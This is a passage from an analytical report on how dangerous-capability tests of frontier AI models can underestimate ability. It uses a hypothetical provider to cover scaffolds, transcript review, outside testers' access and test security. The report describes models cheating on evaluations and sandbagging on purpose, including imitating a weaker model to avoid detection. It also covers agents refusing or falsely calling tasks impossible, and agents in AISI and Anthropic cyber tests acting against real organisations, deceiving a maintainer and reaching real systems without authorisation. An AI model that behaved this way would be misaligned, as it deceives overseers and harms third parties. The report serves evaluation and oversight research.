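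A few tools that do equivalent work would be enough for the test. Larkfield could more easily justify leaving out expensive laboratory robots than leaving out free software, for example if L4 can reach such robots only through a few facilities that check customers and orders. But the first minimum may still require the test to include design software if the misuse actors in Larkfield's scenarios could use it.

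### What better software leaves unsolved

Someone with better design software still needs practical skill, materials and a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that existing tests may miss important physical bottlenecks, and that answering the sceptics will probably take studies of people doing physical work. Epoch AI is unsure how strong the sceptics' case is. The laboratory trial supports their case for novices with 2025 models. OpenAI also considers hands-on laboratory skill one of the main bottlenecks for novices, which is why so many of its questions are about fixing failed experiments.

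Anthropic's exercises with experts support the same conclusion. Specialists who worked with Mythos 5.1, web search and research tools praised the model for reviewing literature and logistics. They also found scaling errors, doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, and plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Better scaffolding and prompts fixed some of these problems, but the model still produced few original ideas. An attacker who can't recognise such errors might not discover them until an experiment fails. This lack of quick feedback may also limit how much a larger token budget helps, as it seemed to on the medical benchmark.

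In exercises with the newer Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these results from Anthropic's system card. The teams also reported serious problems with the product and its tools that weren't necessarily caused by the model. A poor setup may therefore explain some of the low feasibility, although a better interface wouldn't by itself supply the missing laboratory experience.

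The physical-skill argument is weaker for a team that already has trained staff and a laboratory. Such a team may mainly lack someone who can design something new, and specialised software could help most with that. OpenAI's and Anthropic's higher thresholds concern this kind of help. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as having reached High but not Critical in biology and chemistry. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but not as a substitute for the rare experts needed to make new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the same conclusion. Since both companies already apply safeguards for the lower level, under-elicitation would be most harmful in tests for the higher one.

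Those tests depend heavily on stand-in tasks, because testers can't safely or ethically carry out the harmful ones. OpenAI argues that predicting changes to a well-studied human protein is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly at prediction probably has limited ability at design. This reasoning is sound only if the stand-in is easier in every way that matters. A model might do badly at predicting exact measurements and still find a useful design by generating many candidates and filtering them with good software.

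Success on a stand-in can also mislead. In another retired OpenAI task, a model designed DNA sequences, and other AI models scored them. A high score could have meant that the model had learned biology or just how to exploit the scoring models' mistakes. Anthropic has similar doubts about a test of whether a model's DNA designs would get past manufacturers' safety screening. The automatic grader may reject some valid designs and accept others that wouldn't work biologically, and Anthropic intends to stop using it.

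Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking how well stand-ins predict results on other tasks. Researchers would describe tasks along several dimensions, measure how similar they are, and test whether scores on one harmless task predict scores on similar tasks. As a possible minimum, they suggest that a stand-in's scores should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on tasks that weren't used to build the prediction. This would expose poor stand-ins, but it couldn't prove that a good one predicts the harmful task, because nobody would have results for that task to compare.

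### Chemistry has no comparable evidence

All of OpenAI's tests for its biological and chemical category are biological. OpenAI prioritizes biology because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. That is a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but it doesn't show that models are equally good at biology and chemistry. A protein language model is little help in planning a chemical reaction, so a test that provides that tool can't show what the tested model would do with chemistry software.

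Anthropic had experts try to get help from Mythos 5.1 with chemical scenarios. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it zero out of four, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The ratings are weak evidence either way because so few experts gave them and they differed so widely. Participants generally had web search and research tools, but Anthropic didn't compare results with and without them. Both of its automated tests for new weapons concerned biological sequences.

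This imbalance already appeared in Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, where the section on chemical evaluations and safeguards takes up about one page and the biological results fill about eight. Google's framework covers chemistry and biology in a single domain, which the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) labels "information risks". That label fits tests of what a model can tell people better than tests of an agent that operates scientific software.

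The lack of chemical tests doesn't show that the risk is low, or that tools would raise it as much as they might in biology. ChemCrow and Coscientist showed in 2023 that a language model could operate chemistry tools, so such a setup seems practical to test. A provider could adapt Anthropic's virus-shell experiment by giving a model the same harmless chemistry problem three times: with reasoning alone, with standard chemistry software, and with data from which to build its own prediction tool. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported a chemical test of this kind in its September cards.

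## How can testers tell whether a low score is real?

A low score is good evidence of inability only if the testers know why the model failed. They can find many faults by reading the records of failed runs. When AISI did this for a set of hacking puzzles, it found that one model had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Other causes may not show up in the records, such as a model deliberately doing badly without writing anything about it. The best check for that is to train the model briefly on the same kind of task and see whether its score rises sharply, but this doesn't always work.

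### Which failures can testers fix?

In its March 2024 guidelines, METR tells testers to sort failures by how easily more elicitation would remove them.

| Type of failure | Examples | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions. The model refuses, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its tokens left. | Fix it wherever it appears, even in the final test |
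| "Real" | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or forgets what it learned earlier. | Try to fix it on practice tasks, but leave it alone in the final test |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. | Either fix it in the final test, or fix it on practice tasks and accept the failures that remain |

A "real" failure is one without an obvious fix, but it may still be caused by an inadequate scaffold. In one of METR's examples, an agent on a long task struggles to fit everything it has learned into its context window. Better compaction now removes much of this problem, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. A failure that testers can't fix today may therefore disappear next year, even with the same model.

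Testers can recognise a spurious failure by checking whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and whether the model keeps erring in the same direction. If the model always gives up too early, a new prompt or a little training could probably fix the problem. If it sometimes gives up too early and sometimes too late, it is misjudging the tasks, which is harder to fix.

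Testers work on the practice tasks until they have fixed every spurious failure they found and dealt with all other major causes of failure, or at least the five most important if new ones keep appearing. If a spurious failure turns up in the final test, they can fix it and either rerun the task or continue from that point, or they can count the run as a success. Counting it as a success is the most cautious choice, but it may credit the model with a skill it lacks. OpenAI's upper bound for GPT-6 Astra has the same drawback because it counts every refused biology question as correct.

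Testers can find signs of a problem in the scores themselves. METR lists failure on easy tasks as a warning sign, as well as wildly varying results on a single task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. A total score that falls after testers exclude or rerun faulty runs is also suspicious, because a provider that wants a low score could misuse its freedom to discard runs.

### Tuning a setup without inflating the score

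Testers who keep adjusting a setup can also end up with a score that is too high. AISI's July 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist that guards against scores that are too high or too low. AISI's researchers first set a baseline and run a small pilot study. They fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also report the changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them and readers can judge how much effort went into the test.

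Testers also have to use separate tasks for tuning and for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests two to five tasks for initial exploration, about 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. Testers should record each change, the reason for it and the result. This record is most useful if they change one thing at a time, because if they switch the prompt and the tools together, they can't tell which made the difference.

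Suppose Larkfield has 40 hacking tasks for L4. It tunes on 30 and holds back 10. Its engineers first fix a fault in the scaffold that cuts off long command outputs. They then read the failed tuning runs and add hints that happen to help with those particular tasks.

| Setup | 30 tuning tasks | 10 held-back tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 9 solved (30%) | 3 solved (30%) |
| Output fault fixed | 15 solved (50%) | 5 solved (50%) |
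| Hints added | 24 solved (80%) | 5 solved (50%) |

With too little tuning, Larkfield would report 30% and miss what a simple repair could achieve. If it tuned and scored L4 on the same tasks, it would report 80%, although the hints don't help with new puzzles. Its best estimate is 50%, but five successes in only ten tasks are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%. Repeating each task would reduce the role of luck in individual runs, but Larkfield would need more tasks to find out whether these ten are typical.

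Picking the best of three equally good scaffolds inflated the score only slightly in the earlier example, but the inflation can be large when testers try many setups on few tasks. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 20 tasks and testers try 20 equally good prompts, the best prompt will solve about 12 tasks on average, or 60%.

However, an attacker may care about only one target and tune a scaffold for it. METR's guidelines allow for this by letting testers fix a tradeoff for an individual task in the final test. Larkfield could report such tailored results separately so that nobody mistakes them for L4's general success rate.

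### What transcripts reveal

In October 2025, AISI published a study of 6,390 transcripts, the full records of agents' attempts at a task. The transcripts came from nine models that each tried 71 hacking puzzles ten times in a plain ReAct loop. Reviewers first read a sample of failed runs. They then compared simple statistics, such as how long each transcript was and how often the model called a tool. Finally, they searched for specific problems with keywords and with another language model.

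AISI identified the model that kept refusing, which it calls B4, from the statistics. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variations on the same refusal. B4 usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 could solve the puzzles it had refused.

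Three other models tended to stop working after an initial attempt. AISI scanned failed attempts at ten puzzles and found that three models, including two of these, declared the task impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20–60% of their messages. Two models barely used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high. Badly formatted tool calls were very rare. AISI didn't fix these problems and rerun the tests, so the study doesn't show how much higher the scores would have been. The newest model from each developer rarely gave up, although one of them triggered a usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts.

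Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts in full. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends focusing on the most informative ones, such as runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Very short successes are also worth reading, because the model may have found a shortcut.

Automated searches of transcripts help, but someone has to check the results. When Dubois and colleagues searched for words such as "sorry", they missed many refusals that models had phrased differently. They then had a language model classify whole transcripts using written definitions, and its labels matched a researcher's for 99% of 400 samples. Even so, their review found agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so they had to widen their definition of an indirect refusal.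 Refusals are fairly easy to label, and an automated search may do much worse at judging whether a model was really trying.

Sometimes a score is low because the tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues searched an airline customer-service benchmark for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which more capable agents did worse. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. An increase of this size makes sense, because if half of the tasks are almost impossible to pass, every agent's score is about half of what it should be. Testers can easily miss such faults if they only compare models, since the ranking may still look reasonable.

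### How cheating distorts a score

A model cheats if it uses a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes beyond the scope of the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that all five models in its analysis of cyber tests tried to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the task and probed the test software for answers.

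The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor can miss attempts to cheat. Asking the models isn't a reliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. But most attempts don't change the score. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and it isn't aware of any cheating that it missed in its published results. CAISI found in 2025 that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. On a set of 40 hacking puzzles, for example, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online.

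Cheating can also make a score too low. If testers count a run with cheating as a failure, they don't learn whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR (2026) had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 50% time horizon on software tasks depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
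| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the 71-hour estimate has an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would be better, but a provider may not have time to do this before a release.

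Breaking the rules of a test can be evidence of a dangerous capability. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to take down a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. This didn't show that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw, but it did show that GPT-4o could do what an attacker who wanted the server offline would need.

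In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. A score of zero would not have reflected this attempt, so testers should leave such runs out of the score and report them as separate evidence.

### When a model hides its ability

Under the Code, testers should minimise the risk that a model deceives them. One form of deception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong on purpose because it expected a penalty for doing too well. Recent models often show signs of recognising tests, and they may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

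In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) examined how well testers can spot a model that hides its ability. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those models. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It got two right after another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

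Models that were underperforming on purpose were hardest to catch when they had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers. Their deliberate errors looked like real mistakes, so reading the transcripts carefully was not enough to catch them.

### Fine-tuning as a check

Testers don't need to know whether a model is sandbagging if they can bring out its full ability. In 2024, METR suggested checking an elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, which performs poorly unless given a secret password. If the procedure works, the lock should make no difference to the final score. Greenblatt and colleagues used such models that year to stress-test elicitation methods, including further training.

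Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a question from the test, and every model returned to full performance. Training the models not to refuse didn't work, and neither did training them on tasks where they weren't sandbagging.

Some of the honest models also improved, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was hiding a capability. But if one example is enough to raise the score in a dangerous capability test, the provider should use the higher score in its risk assessment, whatever the cause.

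This method needs a correct demonstration of the task. Testers can easily supply one for the benchmark questions that Taylor and colleagues used, but for a long network attack, someone would have to produce a record of a successful attack. If no person or model has completed the task, testers have nothing to train the model on. The sandbagging models also came from a single base model, and a simple password lock may be easier to train away than sandbagging that a model does for its own reasons.

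Research from 2026 is divided on how reliable the check is. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) assumes that fine-tuning brings out hidden ability when testers have the model's weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) presents an alternative that uses internal activity from honest answers, but testers of a real sandbagging model may have no honest answers to use.

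*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) found that fine-tuning can fail even on password-locked models. The table shows each method's accuracy on four small test models. Two had a password lock, and two had gone through "circuit-breaking", which reroutes a model's internal activity. An instruct model has been trained to follow instructions, unlike a base model.

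| Method | Locked base model | Locked instruct model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| The paper's own method, which alters parts of the network | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

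Putting five examples in the prompt takes almost no effort, yet it worked better than fine-tuning on both locked models. It worked poorly on the circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot between repeated trials, so a low score after one training run is weak evidence that a model has no hidden ability. Testers should try several methods, and repeat the training, before they accept a low score.

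Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a model's full capability for reasons unrelated to deception. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model may do better with its own strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, or may need more examples than testers can provide. The score after fine-tuning is therefore still a lower bound on the model's capability.

METR asks testers to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The testers don't have to rule out that one of a hundred untried ideas would work. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score. Larkfield could give that team its transcripts and a week with L4. If the team found a quick fix that doubled the success rate on held-back tasks, Larkfield would know that its original score had been too low. If the team's best ideas made little difference,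 Larkfield could be more confident in the score.

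## What keeps testers from using the strongest setup?

Testers may use a weaker setup than a determined attacker would, because of cost, limited access, the danger of the test itself or the need to keep hazardous information secret. A provider can solve most cost and access problems by spending more and giving testers more access. Safety and secrecy sometimes justify leaving out a particular tool or task, but they rarely justify a poor scaffold or a small token budget.

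### Money and time

A single attempt at a cyber task is usually cheap, at about $10 on average in AISI's experiments with up to 50 million tokens. The total grows quickly because each choice multiplies the others. Suppose Larkfield wants to try L4 on 80 hacking tasks and adds one improvement at a time:

| Test design | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 80 | $800 |
| Ten attempts per task | 800 | $8,000 |
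| Three scaffolds | 2,400 | $24,000 |
| Both the released and the helpful-only version | 4,800 | $48,000 |
| Five times as many tokens per run | 4,800 | $240,000 |

The last row assumes that cost rises in proportion to tokens.

Even when each run costs little, the total can be large. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of what general benchmarks cost to run, reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 per run. That paid for nine models to go through nine benchmarks once. Running them eight times, to find out how reliable the agents are, would cost about $320,000.

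The choice of scaffold greatly affects cost. One comparison in the survey found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks. Paying more doesn't reliably buy a better score. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. Testers can save money by trying several scaffolds on a sample of tasks and dropping any that cost more without doing better.

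Cutting tasks saves less money on agent tests than on benchmarks of short questions. On short-question benchmarks, researchers can often reduce the computing power by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent tasks, the best method in the survey reduces it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. This method keeps the tasks that agents have solved 30–70% of the time. It is a poor fit for a dangerous capability test because it discards the hardest tasks, where a first success would matter most.

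These sums are small for a large provider. The survey puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, so Larkfield's $240,000 would be less than half a percent of that. Universities and government institutes are much more likely to run out of money. The survey recommends that testers publish their full logs in a shared format, so that the next team can build on them instead of paying to repeat the same runs. A provider can also pay for outside testers' computing power, and under the Code it is already expected to give them an adequate budget.

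A shortage of time is harder to solve with money. Testers can run many attempts in parallel, but they can't fix a fault in the scaffold until a run has revealed it, and then they have to run the task again. GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network took a median of 42.6 hours. At that length, a team with one week could complete at most three rounds of testing and repair, even if it needed no time to read the results. A team with four weeks could complete 15.

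Outside testers have often had to work to the shorter schedule. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, compared with the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests. Longer tests require more supervision from the provider's staff and may delay the release. The model may also change during a long test, so the provider may release a different version from the one tested.

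A provider can reduce this pressure by starting early. Larkfield's testers could build and debug their scaffolds on its previous model, adapt them to unfinished versions of L4, and use the last weeks to repeat the important tests on the final version. If they still found a serious fault just before the release, Larkfield could postpone it.

### Access for outside testers

Outside testers can use only what the provider gives them, while the provider's own team can use any version of the model. Without a helpful-only version, outside testers may mistake refusals for inability. Without the model's written reasoning, they may not be able to tell why it gave up. If they can't fine-tune the model, they can't use one of the main checks for hidden ability.

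The Code calls for "appropriate" access in several places without specifying what this means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make it more concrete, and each level includes everything in the levels before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Helpful-only versions, written reasoning, and safety filters that testers can switch off | Fine-tuning on testers' own data, and the probabilities of possible next tokens | Internal activations, and full control over fine-tuning |
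| Setup | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations and sampling settings | Design of the provider's scaffold |
| Provider's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues match level 1 to what the Code calls best practice, level 2 to the state of the art, and level 3 to methods that go beyond it. This is their own interpretation, based on what companies had made public by January 2026. They suggest level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, level 2 for models with much greater capabilities than their predecessors, and level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the test.

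Level 3 seems too late to start sharing information about the scaffold. The office-work and CORE-Bench experiments showed that a scaffold can hide most of a model's ability, so an outside team that has to write its own in a few weeks may get a much lower score than the provider would. Charnock and colleagues hold this information back because a scaffold's design can be commercially valuable and could help attackers if it leaked. But a provider could run the outside team's tasks in its own scaffold and return the transcripts without handing over the code.

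Deeper access carries other risks. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyber attack. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and testers who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think providers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, staff screening and confidentiality agreements. Testers can also work through an interface that keeps the model's weights on the provider's servers. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 clearly feasible for the leading companies.

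Politics sometimes limits testers' access to models. The UK's AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It had reversed that request by mid-October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access.

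An outside team that lacks access can only say what it was missing and limit its conclusions accordingly. The provider doesn't have that excuse, because it usually decided what to withhold. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* notes that outside testers work under contract to the companies they assess. This may also make it harder for them to insist on more access.

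### When the test itself is dangerous

Until this summer, AISI gave models open internet access in some cyber tests and switched off the developers' cyber filters to find out what a model could do for a capable attacker. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs of one evaluation.

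AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any reliable technical barrier, had prevented it.

Powerful tools, no filters, a hard goal and many attempts make a cyber test strong, but they can also make it dangerous. If an agent does something harmful outside the test in 1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that it will do so at least once in 300 runs, which is roughly the number needed to rule out a 1% success rate. Mythos 5 acted harmfully outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth.

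Some of the causes had little to do with realism. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended limits as the only way to solve the task. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. AISI can fix all of these problems without taking tools away from the model.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during runs, and reassessed how it designs tasks and test environments. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

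Developers have made similar changes. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents, after an outside tester's environment was left connected to the internet by mistake. It paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the model has no internet access. Testers should look for weaknesses in the test environment beforehand and confirm that each task has a solution. The prompt should state what is off limits, and a live monitor should stop any run that goes too far. CyberScoop reported in August that OpenAI had also promised to review outside testers' requests for internet access.

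Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived passwords and keys, and a shutdown procedure that testers have tried in advance.

These measures conflict with testing the strongest setup, because an attacker still has the internet. Lack of access may explain an agent's failure in a sealed environment, but a success there is at least as convincing as it would have been with access. Both Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy under these conditions.

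Testers can replace much of what the internet provides. AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, but a server inside the test environment could hold those tools, along with manuals and recent reports of security flaws. If a task needs a live connection, Anthropic will consider an exception as long as both it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits. No test can safely let an agent deceive strangers, so testers would need volunteers or simulated employees to measure that skill, and these may be easier or harder to fool than real employees.

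The new safeguards can also lower scores. If the monitor ends a run, testers don't know whether the agent would have completed the task by permitted means, so they should report such runs separately from ordinary failures. An instruction to stay within limits might also make a model more cautious than an attacker's prompt would. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has reported how much its new rules change measured capability. Testers could measure part of this effect by running the same tasks in a sealed environment with and without local copies of tools and documentation.

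### Hazardous information

Testers of biological and chemical capabilities have to worry about what others could learn from their results. Charnock and colleagues say detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information about specific pathogens, scaffolding methods or weaknesses in safeguards. They suggest removing sensitive details that aren't central to the results, showing the riskiest reports only to testers with strong security, and using confidentiality agreements.

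This danger limits what testers may run as well as what they may publish. Even when they have to use a harmless stand-in, they can still test a helpful-only version of the model and give it a good scaffold, design software and plenty of tokens. It is already uncertain whether the stand-in predicts performance on the harmful task, and a weak setup would add a second source of error.

Secrecy also makes testing more expensive. The cost survey recommends openly sharing full logs of ordinary benchmarks, but teams can't do this for hazardous tests, so they may have to repeat one another's work. Outsiders also can't check the transcripts for broken tools or refusals. A small group of vetted testers could share the logs, which would avoid some of the repeated work and let a second team look for mistakes.

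Publishing less about a biological tool may offer limited protection, because agents are getting better at working out missing details. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rebuilt biological AI models from their published papers. In October, AISI published its own study of whether coding agents can re-create such tools from limited information. Testers who describe a powerful new scaffold or design method should therefore consider what an agent could do with the description, even if they keep the code private.

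Much of the information readers need to interpret a score is harmless, however. An attacker would learn very little from the token budget, the number of attempts, the general kinds of tools or the use of a helpful-only version. Developers often leave out these details even when they report tests of mathematics or ordinary programming, so concern about revealing hazardous information can't be the main reason for the gaps.

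### Which limits excuse a weaker setup?

Suppose Larkfield tested L4 with only one scaffold because the engineers had a small budget and marketing had already announced a release date. Neither is a good excuse, since Larkfield could pay for more runs and postpone the release. If Larkfield had a helpful-only version but its outside testers didn't, it should give them access and let them repeat the tests that refusals might have affected.

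Larkfield would have a better excuse for testing L4 without live internet access if it couldn't reliably contain the agent, but it would first have to provide safe substitutes for the tools and information an attacker would find online. Safety could also justify using a harmless stand-in for a biological task or leaving the transcripts out of a published report. These excuses cover only what is dangerous, so Larkfield would still have to use a strong scaffold and a large token budget.

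A good reason for restricting a test doesn't make a low score more reliable, because a well-funded attacker won't face the same restriction. If L4 failed a cyber test without internet access, Larkfield should treat the effect of that access as unknown and leave a larger safety margin, the allowance it makes for error when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

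## How strong a misuser or downstream builder must the test match?

A provider should give its model a setup at least as good as the strongest misuse actor in its scenarios could assemble, including whatever that actor could buy or download. Including those tools matters a lot in practice, because the attackers in the cases that Anthropic and the UK's NCSC have described relied heavily on software that other people had written for legitimate work. A provider doesn't have to reproduce a secret harness or a method that nobody has invented yet. If it can't run a test strong enough to match a very well-funded attacker, it has to estimate what it couldn't measure.

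### Four possible standards

The least demanding standard is to test the model in the ordinary product setup, meaning the app or agent that most customers will use. The result reflects typical use, other people can repeat the test, and testers don't have to guess what criminals might do. The setup can be quite strong, since Claude Code did about as well as a research scaffold in METR's comparison. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends it for measuring everyday performance. Few people defend this standard for dangerous capabilities, and it isn't sufficient under any of the elicitation clauses that METR collected. Most customers accept an ordinary product's refusals and usage limits, but a determined misuser looks for a way around them.

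OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta instead aim to match an assumed misuse actor, as the Code's first minimum requires. AISI also designs its cyber tests to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. This standard ties the testing effort to the harm scenario, so a test for a lone novice can require far less effort than one for a criminal group. But the result depends on which actor the provider imagines, and the provider may know little about the most dangerous ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that information about what states can do is classified. The standard also leaves out accidental harm. For example, a company could build an agent with better software than any criminal has, and that agent could unintentionally damage a network.

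Google's framework and the Code's second minimum are based on known or planned integrations. This is the easiest standard to check, because an auditor can list the provider's product plans and the popular public harnesses, then ask which of them the provider tried. That list will miss any harness that a company or criminal group keeps private. The standard also takes account of downstream builders, who may have more engineers than any criminal group and a commercial reason to keep improving their software. Outside developers completed every ARC-AGI-3 level they tried with a model that had scored 30.2% at release.

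The most demanding standard is the strongest setup that anyone could plausibly build. Amazon's promise to look for the outer bounds of a model's capabilities comes closest to it. The Code's definition of elicitation is similar, because it covers everything a model can likely attain, whoever does the work. The best argument for this standard is that good setups spread. A harness that only one laboratory has today may be free to download next year, and a provider that has released a model's weights can't take them back. However, the standard has no natural stopping point, and testers can't tell when they have met it. It can also exaggerate the risk. If only a few of the best engineers could get a model to do something dangerous, safeguards designed as though every user could do it might block a lot of legitimate work.

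The standards for misusers and downstream builders overlap because misusers can use tools that other people built. A criminal can subscribe to an ordinary product and download a public harness, so a test that matches the criminal has to match both the product and the harness. Lack of skill limits what people can build or repair much more than what they can download. A scenario about a novice therefore doesn't justify testing with a scaffold that a novice could have written.

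### What people could extract and what a model might do by itself

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates two purposes of elicitation in *When does capability elicitation bound risk*. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model, for example by scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most harm a model might do if something in real use unlocks dangerous behaviour that the tests didn't. In both cases, testers use a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as what it replaces. A red team stands in for human adversaries, and a deliberately pessimistic version of the model stands in for one that may be hiding its abilities.

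To judge a red team, a provider mainly has to compare its size and skill with those of the people it stands in for. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and its members are probably more skilled. The contractors can't match the world's open-source developers as a whole, but they can read everything those developers publish, just as the terrorists can, so they remain at least as capable as the terrorists. Redwood doubts that any provider could assemble a team to stand in for the entire machine learning research community, which the strongest-setup standard in effect requires.

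Comparing testers' skills with those of misusers is much less useful for harm that a model might do by itself. The model could use an ability that no person has elicited, so even testers more skilled than any misuser could miss it. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that testing for misuse only has to find what humans can elicit, but a model acting against its developer's wishes might be capable of more.

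All four standards describe setups that people build, so none is enough for a scenario in which people lose control of a model. Samwald and colleagues include loss of control among the Code's four specified systemic risks, but the first minimum refers only to misuse actors. The expected use context and the general duty to minimise under-elicitation and deception still matter for loss of control. For that risk, a provider would learn more from fine-tuning and other checks for hidden ability than from assuming a more capable misuser.

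### Can testers outdo attackers?

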